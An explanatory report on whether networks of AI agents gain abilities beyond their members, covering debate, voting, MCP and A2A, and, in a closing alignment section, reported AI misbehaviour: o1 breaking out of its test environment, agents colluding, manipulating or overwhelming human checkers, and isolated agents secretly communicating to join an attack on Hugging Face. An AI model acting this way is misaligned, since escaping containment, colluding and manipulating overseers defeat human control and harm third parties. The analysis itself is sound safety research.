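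Debate between agents can be less accurate than a simple vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, summarises a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues in which five agents debated questions from several tests. A single attempt was right 67.0 per cent of the time on average, and debate raised this to 71.5 per cent. A majority vote on the five agents' first answers, taken before the debate, was right 74.7 per cent of the time.

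Extra computation also helps teams. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reported that a lead agent with several helpers beat a single agent by 90.2 per cent on the company's own research test. Such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and Anthropic attributed much of their advantage to this extra computation. So the result doesn't show that a single agent would have failed with the same number of tokens.

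Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a rule for such comparisons. To show that coordination helped, a team has to beat independent attempts that used at least as many of the resources being compared. Independent attempts that do as well with no more resources are enough to show that it didn't help. He applied this rule to 516 arrangements of agents from nine published studies. The team beat the independent attempts in a fair comparison in 51 and tied or lost in 356, and the published figures were not enough to decide the other 109. Of 123 team wins over a single attempt, 53 disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts.

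These counts show that beating one quick attempt is very weak evidence of a new ability. We can't use them to estimate how often teams help in general, because six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits. Not every comparison at matched computing budgets goes against teams. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compares debate and another team method with repeated attempts and self-correction, and concludes in favour of the teams.

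### What messages can add

There is a mathematical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, call the correct answer Y, everything a single agent can read C, and the messages that members of a team send one another M. The team writes its messages on the basis of C, so

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing tells us about another. The messages can't contain more information about the answer than the material they came from. An ideal reader of C could always write the messages herself and then do whatever the team would have done with them.

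Real models aren't ideal readers, which limits what the argument proves. Messages can help them by making information easier to use. Similarly, a person who has skimmed a 300-page filing may answer a question about it better after reading a colleague's summary, even if the summary adds no information.

Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that require several facts in sequence, giving single agents and teams the same limit on reasoning tokens. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8 per cent and the five kinds of team averaged between 33.3 and 38.8 per cent. With 10,000, the single agent scored 42.6 per cent and the best team 42.3 per cent. When the researchers replaced 70 per cent of the text with random words, a team that worked through the question in stages did clearly better than a single agent. This fits the idea that a team helps when a single agent can't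 make good use of the material. The questions involved only text, without tools, so the results are weak evidence about jobs like designing a spacecraft.

Results with one of Google's models show why Tomašev and colleagues were right to include the word "routinely" in their test. The team that worked in stages answered 72 questions that the single agent got wrong, while the single agent answered 124 that the team got wrong. Either might have done differently on another run, so these results don't establish that only the team could answer those 72 questions.

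Messages can add new information if each agent knows something that the others don't. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi set up such a case with puzzles in which five agents had to choose one of four candidates. All the agents saw the same four clues, which favoured the wrong candidate. Six more clues favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of them, so no agent had all the clues it needed unless the group shared them.

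| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the clues | 92.5% |
| Guessing at random | 25.0% |
| Debate with messages from unrelated puzzles | 24.8% |
| Debate | 18.2% |
| Vote on 30 separate answers | 1.0% |

The real debate did better than the vote with about the same number of tokens, but this does not show that communication helped, because the agents did even better when Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced their colleagues' messages with irrelevant ones. When an agent and its four colleagues all favoured the wrong candidate, the agent changed its mind about 4 per cent of the time in a real debate and 63 per cent of the time after irrelevant messages. The real messages mostly reinforced a shared mistake. Every agent mentioned both of its private clues in only 6 per cent of the puzzles.

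This is a good way to test the patchwork hypothesis, because it withholds from each member something that the group has. The result is much less general than the design, because it comes from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and a better model might share its clues properly. Llama could hardly have lacked the reasoning ability, though, since it usually found the answer when it had all the clues.

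### Specialists in name and in fact

In many teams of AI agents, the "physicist" and the "critic" are the same model with different instructions. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, examined six systems that choose or design their own teams. In one of these, the agents agreed at once in about 70 per cent of cases with GPT-4o and over 90 per cent with GPT-5. Accuracy was 54.4 per cent when every agent was called an assistant and 53.4 per cent when the agents had expert roles. Another system searched for the best way to organise a team, and half of its 14 final designs ran one set of instructions three times and combined the answers.

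The researchers compared all six systems with a majority vote among five answers from a single agent. On science questions, software repair and web research, the vote generally did at least as well, often for less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was difficult mathematics, where some teams built from the strongest models did better than the vote.

They then designed a task to suit teams. Each of 588 problems contains tables of share prices and a list of several investors' trades. The solver must work out when each investor could have reached a certain profit or loss, and then which got there first or last. The investors don't affect one another, so agents can work on them separately. With the vote, GPT-5 solved 57.0 per cent. The best self-designed team solved 6 percentage points more, at 1.9 times the cost. A team that the researchers designed solved 96.5 per cent for about the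 same cost as the vote.

This is the clearest gain from organisation in any of these experiments, and it comes from dividing the work well. One agent turned the problem into a structured plan, and an ordinary Python program sent each investor's trades to agents that looked up prices and did the calculations. The program then compared the results. So the researchers had already solved the hardest part of the coordination, and the single agent had no such program. The result shows that several limited agents can do excellent work within a good structure. It is weak evidence that a network is generally intelligent, because a general system has to find the right structure for an unfamiliar task, and the systems that tried to do so improved very little.

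Using different models may help more. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that on a formal-logic test, a mixture of models did better than the same number of copies of the best one. Since the number of agents was equal, this is good evidence that the models complemented one another, at least in formal logic.

However, a group that includes an expert can still do worse than the expert alone. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that self-organised teams of different models scored between 6.3 and 41.1 per cent below their best member on standard AI tests, even when the teams were told who the expert was.

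*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) gives a condition that helps to reconcile these results. Giving the most confident agents more influence is better than giving all agents fixed weights only if the group gains more from specialisation than it loses by averaging out fewer of its members' different mistakes and by sometimes following an agent that is confident and wrong. The earlier toy router had the same problem when it chose the wrong specialist.

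### Are some groups of people generally clever?

In 2010 Anita Woolley and four colleagues published a study in *Science* that tested 699 people, in groups of two to five, on tasks such as brainstorming, solving puzzles and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and a single statistical factor accounted for more than 40 per cent of the variation between groups. The researchers called this factor collective intelligence, by analogy with the general factor that psychologists find in individual IQ tests. It was only weakly related to the average intelligence of the members or to the intelligence of the cleverest member. Groups did better when their members were good at reading other people's feelings and took turns to speak.

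Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta disagreed in a 2017 paper, arguing that clever groups are mostly groups of clever people. In three studies with 312 people, they found that the members' own IQs accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and that taking turns didn't matter. A larger analysis by Riedl and colleagues in 2021 combined 22 studies with 1,356 groups. It found the general factor again, and the way a group worked together predicted it better than the members' skill did. Woolley co-wrote this analysis, but its size makes it hard to dismiss the idea that collaboration matters.

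Both sides are trying to explain why some groups do better than others. Neither result shows whether a group can do what its best member can't. There could be a strong general factor even if every group in a study did slightly worse than its cleverest member would have done alone, because the good groups would still be better than the bad ones at everything.

The human studies are more useful as a model for testing breadth. Researchers could give many teams of AI agents the same varied set of tasks and check whether teams that do well at finance also do well at planning and design. They would have to control for the ability of the models, because otherwise teams made of better models would do best on every task and produce a general factor even if coordination contributed nothing.

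### Collectives of agents that are already general

In "From AGI to ASI", Genewein and colleagues discuss what groups could do if every member already had human-level general intelligence. Under the patchwork hypothesis, by contrast, general intelligence first appears in the group. A thousand AGIs might together outperform any human organisation even if a thousand narrower agents could never together form one AGI.

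They mostly argue for the collective route by analogy. A research institution can solve problems that no single scholar could, so a well-organised group of AGIs might do the same on a larger scale. They also argue that AI agents, being software, can exchange information very quickly. An AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee, so the company might need fewer layers of management. These arguments are plausible, but fast communication won't help much if agents leave out the facts that matter, as they did in the clue puzzles.

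Genewein and colleagues suggest that ability might grow in proportion to the size and speed of a collective, or even faster. They cite studies of how adding agents trades time against total tokens, but these studies measure efficiency rather than ability. A hundred agents that finish a report in a minute instead of an hour save time, but a single agent given the hour may be able to write any report the group can. A test of whether the group has a new ability should therefore give the single agent enough time to finish.

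Genewein and colleagues are more cautious about specialisation, observing that today's AI groups often gain only from doing many things at once, whereas human organisations also benefit from having people with different skills. They say that specialisation in these groups is often superficial, and that it is an open question whether copies of one model can be more than the sum of their parts. Jwalapuram and colleagues' measurements support the claim that specialisation is often superficial.

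The report also describes a possible feedback loop. Specialists use fewer resources, the collective uses the freed resources to run more agents, and the larger collective can support more specialists. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein couldn't have developed general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food. This is a good explanation of how human societies came to support physicists, but it is still hypothetical for AI. The report says the loop might play a major or a minor role.

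### An experiment on breadth

Suppose the developers of a network claim that it is a patchwork AGI. An examiner could require them to freeze its members, tools and method of coordination. The examiner would then choose 50 unfamiliar tasks in each of ten cognitive domains. Otherwise the developers could tailor the network to the tasks, and some of the credit for its performance would belong to them, as it does with a harness built for one game.

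The examiner would then set the same tasks to each member alone, with all the network's tools and information and at least as large a budget. "Alone" needs a definition, because an agent that can consult fresh copies of itself is already a team. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's definition of a single line of work would do, in which each step may use the original task and the agent's own earlier output, but nothing from another line of work. The examiner should also let the members make repeated attempts and put them to a vote, and should try a router that gives each task to the most suitable member without letting the members cooperate. The router would show how much of the network's range comes from different members handling different tasks.

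She would run each arrangement about ten times on every task. A task might count as beyond the members if the network solved it at least eight times and none of these other arrangements solved it more than once. To find out why the network succeeded, she could replace the agents' messages with messages from other tasks, or give every agent the same role. If the scores stayed the same after one of these changes, whatever she had changed wasn't responsible for the success.

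The results should be reported for each domain, because an average can hide a lack of breadth. A network that beats its members by 40 percentage points in finance and by nothing in the other nine domains has an average gain of 4 points. A network that gains 4 points in every domain has the same average, but on a single run that is only two extra tasks out of 50 in each domain, which could easily be luck. Convincing evidence would be a substantial gain in most of the ten domains, including some where the work doesn't split neatly into parallel parts. Kim and colleagues found a substantial gain in one of six domains for the teams they tested with an orchestrator.

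The examiner should also use current models, since most of those in the studies so far date from 2025 or earlier.

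## What software engineering adds to the argument

Programmers had learnt to build systems too large for one person to understand long before anyone built teams of AI agents. Drexler borrows two principles from them. Modularity means dividing a system's functions among separate parts. Abstraction means separating what a part does from how it does it, so that people can use it without knowing how it works. He expects both principles to hold even for superintelligent services.

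### Hiding decisions

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, asked how programmers should divide a system into parts. His example was a small program that indexes lines of text. It repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, then lists all the versions in alphabetical order. It turns "the red planet" into "planet the red", "red planet the" and "the red planet", so a reader can find the line under any of its words.

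Most programmers would make each step a module, with one to read the text, one to shift the words, one to sort the results and one to print them. But then every module works directly on the stored text, so every module depends on how it is stored. If the programmers packed four characters into each unit of memory and later decided to store one per unit, they would have to change every module.

Parnas preferred to have a single module handle storage. Other modules use it to get, say, the third character of the second word of line 10. If the programmers change the storage method, they rewrite only that module. Parnas called this information hiding, because each module hides a design decision from the rest. A module's interface consists of the requests it accepts and the results it returns.

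Parnas pointed out that the two versions of the program could be identical once a computer had assembled them. The difference matters to people who have to change or understand the program, but no test of the running program would reveal it. A modular design is therefore not evidence for or against intelligence.

Parnas also observed that the programs people usually cited as problem systems were already highly modular. Dividing a system helps only if it is divided in the right places. Teams of AI agents often divide work by steps, as the Minecraft team did with its researcher, inventory checker and crafter. He advised against dividing programs this way, although his reason was that they would be hard to change, not that they would perform badly.

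### What a client needs to know

A client judges a module by what it returns, much as someone applying a behavioural criterion judges a system by what it does. If two programs always return equally good heat-shield designs at the same speed and price, a customer has no reason to care which one she uses. This fits Drexler's premise that what matters about an AI system's intelligence is what it can do.

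But engineers ignore a module's internal workings for convenience, without making any claim about intelligence. They would use a lookup table to multiply small numbers, and they would use Block's conversation machine if anyone could build it. Block could agree that the machine provided an excellent service and still deny that it was intelligent.

The comparison also weakens as requests become more open-ended. An interface's contract specifies which requests are valid and which results are correct. In Parnas's program, an invalid request, such as one for the fifth word of a three-word line, triggers an error routine. The request "Design a spacecraft for tourists" has no complete list of valid variations and no single correct answer. A general system must also handle requests that nobody imagined when writing the contract.

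Google's *How A2A is Building a World of Collaborative Agents* draws a similar contrast, calling ordinary software interfaces "rigid and deterministic" and agents "fluid and autonomous". Google was promoting its own way of connecting agents, but if the description is accurate, an agent's interface gives a client much less information about what she will get than the interface of Parnas's storage module does.

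Drexler's model includes services that criticise proposals, test products before release and assess them afterwards, which would catch many mistakes. But judging an unfamiliar spacecraft is also an open-ended task, so the contract for the critic service would be as incomplete as the one for the design service.

### How AI services connect today

Engineers use the term "compound AI system" for a product that combines several models, tools or other programs. Two open standards help connect such parts. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024 and which connects AI agents to tools and data. An MCP server lists its tools, and the agent's software calls one by name, such as "search", and supplies the search terms.

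Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, connects agents to one another. As AI Central's *Protocols in Production* explains, each agent has an Agent Card, a file describing what it can do, what input it accepts and where to reach it. Other agents can send it tasks and follow its progress without seeing its memory or tools. A customer-support agent might use MCP to look up an account and A2A to pass the case to a billing agent that can issue a refund.

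Both standards changed a lot in 2026. In July, the Model Context Protocol's release announcement (2026) reported that the protocol's main software kits were being downloaded nearly half a billion times a month. Downloads don't measure the number of users, because automated systems often download the same software repeatedly. A2A's developers finalised its first stable version in March, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*, and the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation in August. In April, Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported that more than 150 organisations supported A2A. But supporting a standard is easier than using it, and in November Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) reported that only 5 of 22 AI firms used A2A.

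This is close to the arrangement Drexler described, in which clients use services through interfaces and don't look inside. The services in a pool need a way to exchange messages, but a messaging standard can't ensure that the messages contain what the recipient needs. The agents in the clue puzzles were able to communicate but rarely shared all their clues.

An Agent Card doesn't prove ability either. The latest version of A2A lets an agent's owner sign the card cryptographically. The signature shows who issued the card, but an agent that translates badly can still have a genuine signature. In Drexler's task space, by contrast, a service's position would depend on which tasks it performs well.

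The standards are also unfinished. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) write in *The New MCP Roadmap* that agents' work no longer fits a pattern of single requests and responses, because jobs run longer and clients need to redirect them midway. MCP's permission system is still designed for a person to approve access in a browser. Its maintainers have not yet standardised how an agent proves its identity or gives a sub-agent limited authority.

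### Good parts that fail together

Suppose the physics program reports a re-entry temperature of 1,600, in Celsius, and the spacecraft program reads it as Fahrenheit. The spacecraft program then chooses a heat shield for about 870 degrees Celsius, and the craft burns up. Both programs had passed their own tests, because the first calculated the right temperature and the second chose the right shield for the number it received.

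Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* explains that the message format in A2A's stable version dropped a label that identified each message's type and changed the status "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING". An agent using the new format and a client written for the old one could therefore each pass their own tests and still be unable to work together.

Vague contracts cause trouble too. An engineer quoted in TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI* said his company received many bug reports before MCP's maintainers made its authorisation rules more explicit. Drexler himself expected "unintended, perverse interactions" among services to be routine.

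Even a clear interface may not hide everything it is supposed to. The programmer Joel Spolsky illustrated this problem in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002) with TCP, the method computers use to send data reliably over the internet. TCP runs on top of IP, which can lose or garble messages. A program that uses TCP can normally ignore these faults, but if somebody cuts the cable, resending will not get the message through. Spolsky's law is that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky". Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* calls the law overly dogmatic, since some software for multiplying very large numbers behaves identically on any hardware. But it accepts that the law is essentially true, and adds that nobody could maintain large programs without abstractions.

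Abstractions also leak in AI services. An ordinary program that calls a library function works equally well whether the library contains ten other functions or a thousand. But a language model has to read the list of tools before choosing one, and it chooses less accurately when a server offers hundreds, according to ITmedia's *MCPが最新ロードマップを発表*. MCP's maintainers therefore plan to reveal tools gradually.

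Designers sometimes hide information that the model could use. Earlier versions of MCP could keep track of unfinished work in the connection itself, where the model couldn't see it. In the July version, a server that needs to keep track of a job gives the model a label, which the model passes back with its next request. The maintainers found that this worked better, partly because the model could carry the label from one tool to another.

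### Looking at the whole, and looking inside

Engineers deal with such failures partly by testing components together, which they call integration testing. Ordering a heat shield and simulating a re-entry in such a test would have caught the confusion over temperatures. Engineers also monitor the system after release, because customers make requests that testers never thought of.

Integration tests and monitoring are still behavioural, but engineers also read the code. Willison (2002) quotes Spolsky's view in *Leaky abstractions* that the only competent way to deal with leaks is to learn how the abstraction works and what is underneath it. An engineer who finds the line that reads Celsius as Fahrenheit knows that the program will misread every temperature it receives from the physics program, including those nobody has tested.

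This practice fits the view that behaviour is evidence of ability and that looking inside a system can supply more. It doesn't go as far as Block's psychologism, because engineers look inside only to predict what the system will do.

Reading the code is also less useful for AI than for ordinary software. An engineer can read the program that sends tasks to different models, but she can't learn much by reading the billions of numbers inside a model. She can inspect more of a pool of services than of a single model, because she can record the messages between services. But if one foundation model does nearly all the work, most of what she wants to know is hidden inside that model.

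### Ninety-nine per cent is not enough

Coordinated services often have to complete many steps in a row. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Voting at every step helps enormously. If three copies of a service attempt each step and the system takes the majority answer, a step succeeds when at least two copies are right:

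0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997

The chance of completing all 100 steps is then 0.9997¹⁰⁰, or about 97 per cent.

This calculation assumes the copies make their mistakes independently, but copies of one model may misread an instruction in the same way. Suppose half of the errors are shared, so that every copy gives the same wrong answer on 0.5 per cent of steps, and the rest are independent.

| Method | Chance of 100 correct steps |
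|---|---|
| One attempt at each step | 37% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 97% |
| Majority of three, half of errors shared | 60% |
| Majority of three, all errors shared | 37% |

With half the errors shared, even a thousand copies couldn't raise the chance above 61 per cent. It would rise further only if the copies failed on different steps or failed less often.

### A million steps without an error

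Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In an earlier study, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost completely with more.

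The researchers' system, MAKER, gave every move to a separate agent. Each agent received the rules, a general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned the next move and the new position, which the system passed to the next agent. All the agents used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model.

For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model had become confused. If a single answer is right with probability p and the system requires a lead of k votes, the correct answer wins with a probability of at least

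1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

provided that p is more than a half and errors are independent. With p at 99 per cent and a lead of three, the wrong answer wins only about once in a million moves. But there are more than a million moves, so the chance of a perfect solution is about 34 per cent. A lead of four raises it to about 99 per cent. GPT-4.1-mini made a mistake on only about one move in 1,000, so a lead of three was enough. MAKER solved the whole puzzle without an error.

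The small steps were essential, because if each agent had to make 1,000 moves, each with 99 per cent accuracy, only about one answer in 23,000 would be completely right. The system would have to generate a huge number of long answers before it had any correct ones to count.

The errors were independent enough for voting to work, but not completely independent. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two runs never made a mistake on the same move, but in the full run, one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers helped mainly by reducing the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

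Meyerson and colleagues describe the result as a "multi-agent advantage", meaning that the group solved a problem a single agent couldn't. That is true if the single agent has to write out the whole solution in one go, but MAKER's agents were separate requests to one model, and an ordinary program assigned each step. The experiment is excellent evidence that small steps and voting can make an unreliable model reliable, but it gives no evidence of breadth because every agent did the same job.

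### When nobody has divided the task

The Towers of Hanoi is almost ideal for this method. The researchers had already defined a step and supplied the strategy. Each agent needed to know little beyond the position of the disks, and correct answers were always identical. A few lines of ordinary code can also solve the puzzle, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They chose it to test whether models could carry out a plan, and deferred testing whether models could devise one.

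Designing a spacecraft for tourists is different in each of these respects. Nobody has listed the steps. Three good engineers might propose three different, acceptable heat shields, so a vote that counted only identical answers would have no winner. The next engineer would need to know which shield her colleagues had chosen and why. And if the plan doesn't account for some passengers being 80 years old, the craft will injure them even if all million steps are executed perfectly.

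Meyerson and colleagues have begun to automate the planning. In a preliminary version of MAKER, some agents split a task into two simpler ones, and others vote on the proposed splits. The process repeats until the pieces are small enough to solve. The researchers report promising results on multiplying long numbers, which is hard for language models. But children learn a standard method for breaking up a long multiplication, and most unfamiliar engineering problems have no such method. The researchers leave open whether some important tasks can't be divided into small enough steps, or would take too much computation to divide.

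An examiner could measure how much an expert's plan contributes by giving a pool of services unfamiliar projects with and without one. If the pool did nearly as well without the plans, it would be doing most of its own planning. She could measure the contribution of the spacecraft company's engineers in a similar way.

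## What follows for alignment

A pool of AI services that could plan and build a spacecraft could also do great damage. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act as their designers, their users and others they affect would want. Much of the fear of misaligned AI concerns a single system with one open-ended goal. Bostrom argued that such a system would have reasons to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off or changing its goal, since these steps help with almost any goal. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, give the example of an agent that only calculates digits of π. It has a reason to take everyone else's computers because it could use them to calculate more digits.

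A behavioural standard for general intelligence doesn't require a system to have a unified goal, since it concerns only the tasks the system can perform. But some people expect any highly intelligent system to be rational, and think that rationality leads to unified goals.

### What rational choice requires

Their argument starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that chooses between gambles and satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

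- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when someone mixes the same chance of a third outcome into both.

The theorem says that one can then assign a number, or utility, u(x) to each outcome x so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

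EU = Σ p(x) × u(x)

where p(x) is the probability of x. It is tempting to conclude that any very intelligent system must be maximising something, and that a group of such systems would act as one big maximiser.

Drexler accepts the theorem but denies that it has these consequences. An agent violates the axioms only by making choices that no utility function could fit. An agent that never acts, acts only once, or values all outcomes equally can't make such choices. Drexler's translation program, which keeps nothing from one job to the next, also satisfies the axioms trivially. A car could use superintelligent predictions of what people would approve of and still only drive to the address its passenger chose.

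If the axioms are this easy to satisfy, we learn little about how dangerous a system is by calling it a "utility maximiser". The π calculator and the translator are both utility maximisers. The important difference is that the calculator's utilities depend on the state of the whole world for as long as it runs, while the translator's task extends no further than the text it produces.

### Three services that go round in circles

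Even when every service has a clear and consistent goal, the group need not have one. Three services have to choose which craft the spacecraft company will build, and they rank the designs as follows:

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Capsule | Glider | Shuttle |
| Safety | Glider | Shuttle | Capsule |
| Sales | Shuttle | Capsule | Glider |

Each service satisfies the axioms, since we can give its first choice a utility of 3, its second 2 and its third 1. But if they vote, the capsule beats the glider by two votes to one, the glider beats the shuttle, and the shuttle beats the capsule. A utility function for the group would need

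u(capsule) > u(glider) > u(shuttle) > u(capsule)

which is impossible. A supplier could even exploit the group. If the company planned a capsule, the majority would pay a small fee to switch to a shuttle, then another to switch to a glider, and a third to go back to the capsule.

The result depends on the voting rule. If the services added up their points instead, each design would get six, and the group would have a valid utility function that valued all three equally. If an orchestrator held two votes in sequence, with the winner of the first facing the remaining design, it could get any design it wanted by choosing the order. For instance, putting the capsule against the glider first leads to the shuttle. So a group without a goal of its own may still carry out the goal of whatever sets its agenda.

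Drexler adds that there is no standard way to combine different agents' utilities, and that rational agents sometimes reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another available one. Their client may welcome conflict between them, because she wants the service that criticises a design to work against the one that proposed it.

His argument refutes the claim that a system of rational agents *must* be a utility maximiser, but it doesn't show that real systems won't be utility maximisers. The cycle above occurs only if the services rank the outcomes differently. If all three were copies of one model with the same ranking, every vote would reproduce that ranking. Pierucci and colleagues cite research in which larger language models gave more transitive answers when asked to choose between pairs of outcomes, and a utility function fitted their choices better. Survey answers are weak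 evidence of what a model will pursue when it acts, but they make it harder to assume that the components have no preferences to unify.

### How services could start to act like an agent

A scattered set of services can't decide to become a single agent in order to gain power, because it would already have to be an agent to make that decision. Drexler rightly calls this version of the worry circular. However, agent-like behaviour could arise without any decision.

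Behaviour that looks goal-directed could arise through selection. Drexler mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot trained partly to make its conversations as long as possible. Even without such an objective, customers might spend more time with whichever chatbot was hardest to leave. If use of one version grew 10 per cent faster each month than use of its rivals, it would go from 1 per cent of the market to half in about four years. The surviving chatbot would behave as if it wanted people's attention, although nobody had given it that goal.

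Training can produce unintended goals too. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained agents on levels that always had a coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents still ran and jumped skilfully past the obstacles, but ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Pierucci and colleagues use this case to show that an agent's abilities can carry over to new situations when the intended goal doesn't. They also argue that training may favour programs that search for good actions internally, because one compact search method can replace a huge number of stored responses. If so, training a service for a bounded task doesn't guarantee that it has learnt a bounded goal.

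Competition also pushes companies towards building agents, since a service that seeks profit wherever it can may earn more than one that waits for orders. Drexler thought people might well build such "money-maximizers", and that these would pose particularly difficult problems. He also conceded that evolution had produced powerful agents from lesser cognitive systems, and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Good services would make dangerous agents easier to build and give criminals better tools. He claimed only that the services model would reduce the problem of controlling AGI, not solve it.

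### Four advantages and what they assume

Drexler's first reason for expecting services to be safer is that their tasks are bounded. Optimising a machine for one job usually makes it worse at others. A racing car, for example, can't carry a busload of passengers. He expected the same of AI. Abilities that a translation service doesn't need would cost money to train and run, so developers who cared about cost would leave them out.

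This assumes that developers treat unneeded abilities and side effects as drawbacks, and that building a narrow system is cheaper than reusing a broad one. Foundation models have undermined the second assumption, since a company may now use a general model for translation. Giving a system a bounded task also doesn't limit the means it uses. OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to complete a bounded task.

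Competition between providers is supposed to help because a client can compare several proposals and reject a bad one, but this works only if the providers don't collude. Drexler argued that collusion is fragile when there are many participants with different histories, information and objectives, and when a single defector can expose the rest. Collusion is easier when a few similar systems deal with one another repeatedly and can see what the others do. Services that can't change or remember past jobs also have no chance to negotiate. This all assumes diversity, which even a market with many providers may lack if most services run on the same two or three foundation models.

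Using separate critics to check proposals also assumes that the models' errors are independent. Copies of one model may all miss the same dangerous design, just as they may all make the same mistake in a vote. Even independent critics have to be capable enough to detect dangerous or deceptive proposals, and Pierucci and colleagues warn that more capable agents can learn to deceive weaker ones. Somebody also has to act on the criticism, even when that would delay a launch.

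People can make the important decisions between steps. Drexler distinguishes fast, tactical decisions, such as when to fire a defensive missile, from strategic ones. American nuclear strategy provides for very fast responses, but governments have revised the strategy itself over decades. He reasons that an AI able to make an excellent strategic decision could instead offer people several excellent options, and that senior decision-makers would want to keep their authority.

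An adviser might still manipulate the person who decides. Drexler's remedy is to change what developers reward. For example, a new descent plan might be worth $10 million to a client if she adopts it, and she might have a 50 per cent chance of adopting it after an honest description and a 90 per cent chance after an exaggerated one. If developers reward the adviser for results, the honest description is worth $5 million on average and the exaggerated one $9 million. If they instead reward it for the plan's value assuming she adopts it, both descriptions are worth $10 million, so the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating. But customers also choose between advisers, and Drexler admitted that competition for customers could favour advice that is appealing but harmful.

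Human decisions protect people only if someone has the time and knowledge to make them properly. If 1,000 agents each ask for one approval an hour and each approval takes a minute, the company needs 17 people doing nothing else. A minute may be enough to approve an order for bolts but not a new heat shield. Tomašev and colleagues add that a highly capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate the people who check it.

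### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Services that would each pass a safety test alone can also do harm together. Some of this harm comes from misunderstandings, like the confusion between Celsius and Fahrenheit that burned up a spacecraft in the earlier example. Better standards can prevent misunderstandings, because every service involved has failed at its own task. Collusion is harder to prevent because the services involved are succeeding at their tasks.

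Economists study it with the Cournot model, in which companies choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Suppose two companies make heat-shield tiles, and an AI service sets each company's daily output. If they make Q tonnes a day between them, the price is 12 − Q thousand dollars a tonne. For simplicity, production costs nothing.

| Output of each company | Price per tonne | Daily income of each company |
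|---|---|---|
| 4 tonnes | $4,000 | $16,000 |
| 3 tonnes | $6,000 | $18,000 |

Four tonnes each is the competitive result, because neither company could then earn more by changing only its own output. At three tonnes each, one company could raise its output to 4.5 tonnes and earn $20,250 that day. But the other would probably respond, and over many days both services may learn that limiting output earns more. Customers then pay 50% more for tiles than they would at four tonnes each. Neither service has lied, disobeyed its owner or exchanged a message with the other. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learnt to keep prices high in this way by observing the market alone.

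Testing either service alone would probably not reveal the problem, because making three tonnes of tiles is harmless in itself. In this sense, a collective of safe agents "is not a safe collective by default", as Pierucci and colleagues say.

Agents can also coordinate when their developers intend to keep them apart. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the research organisation METR, that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. Large numbers of agents, which Drexler listed among the obstacles to collusion, evidently give little protection when the agents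 share an aim.

### Governing the network

If the danger lies partly in how agents interact, making each agent safer won't remove it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that agents trade services inside a controlled market with four layers of protection:

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Make harmful collective behaviour difficult or expensive | Controlled links to the outside world, charges for harm to others, automatic halts |
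| Baseline agent safety | Admit only agents that meet minimum standards | Resistance to malicious prompts, reliable shutdown, a separate enclosure for each agent |
| Monitoring and oversight | Detect and respond to new kinds of failure | Live risk indicators, independent human overseers, deliberate attacks by testers |
| Regulation | Hold people and companies responsible | Legal liability, compulsory standards, insurance, limits on concentrated power |

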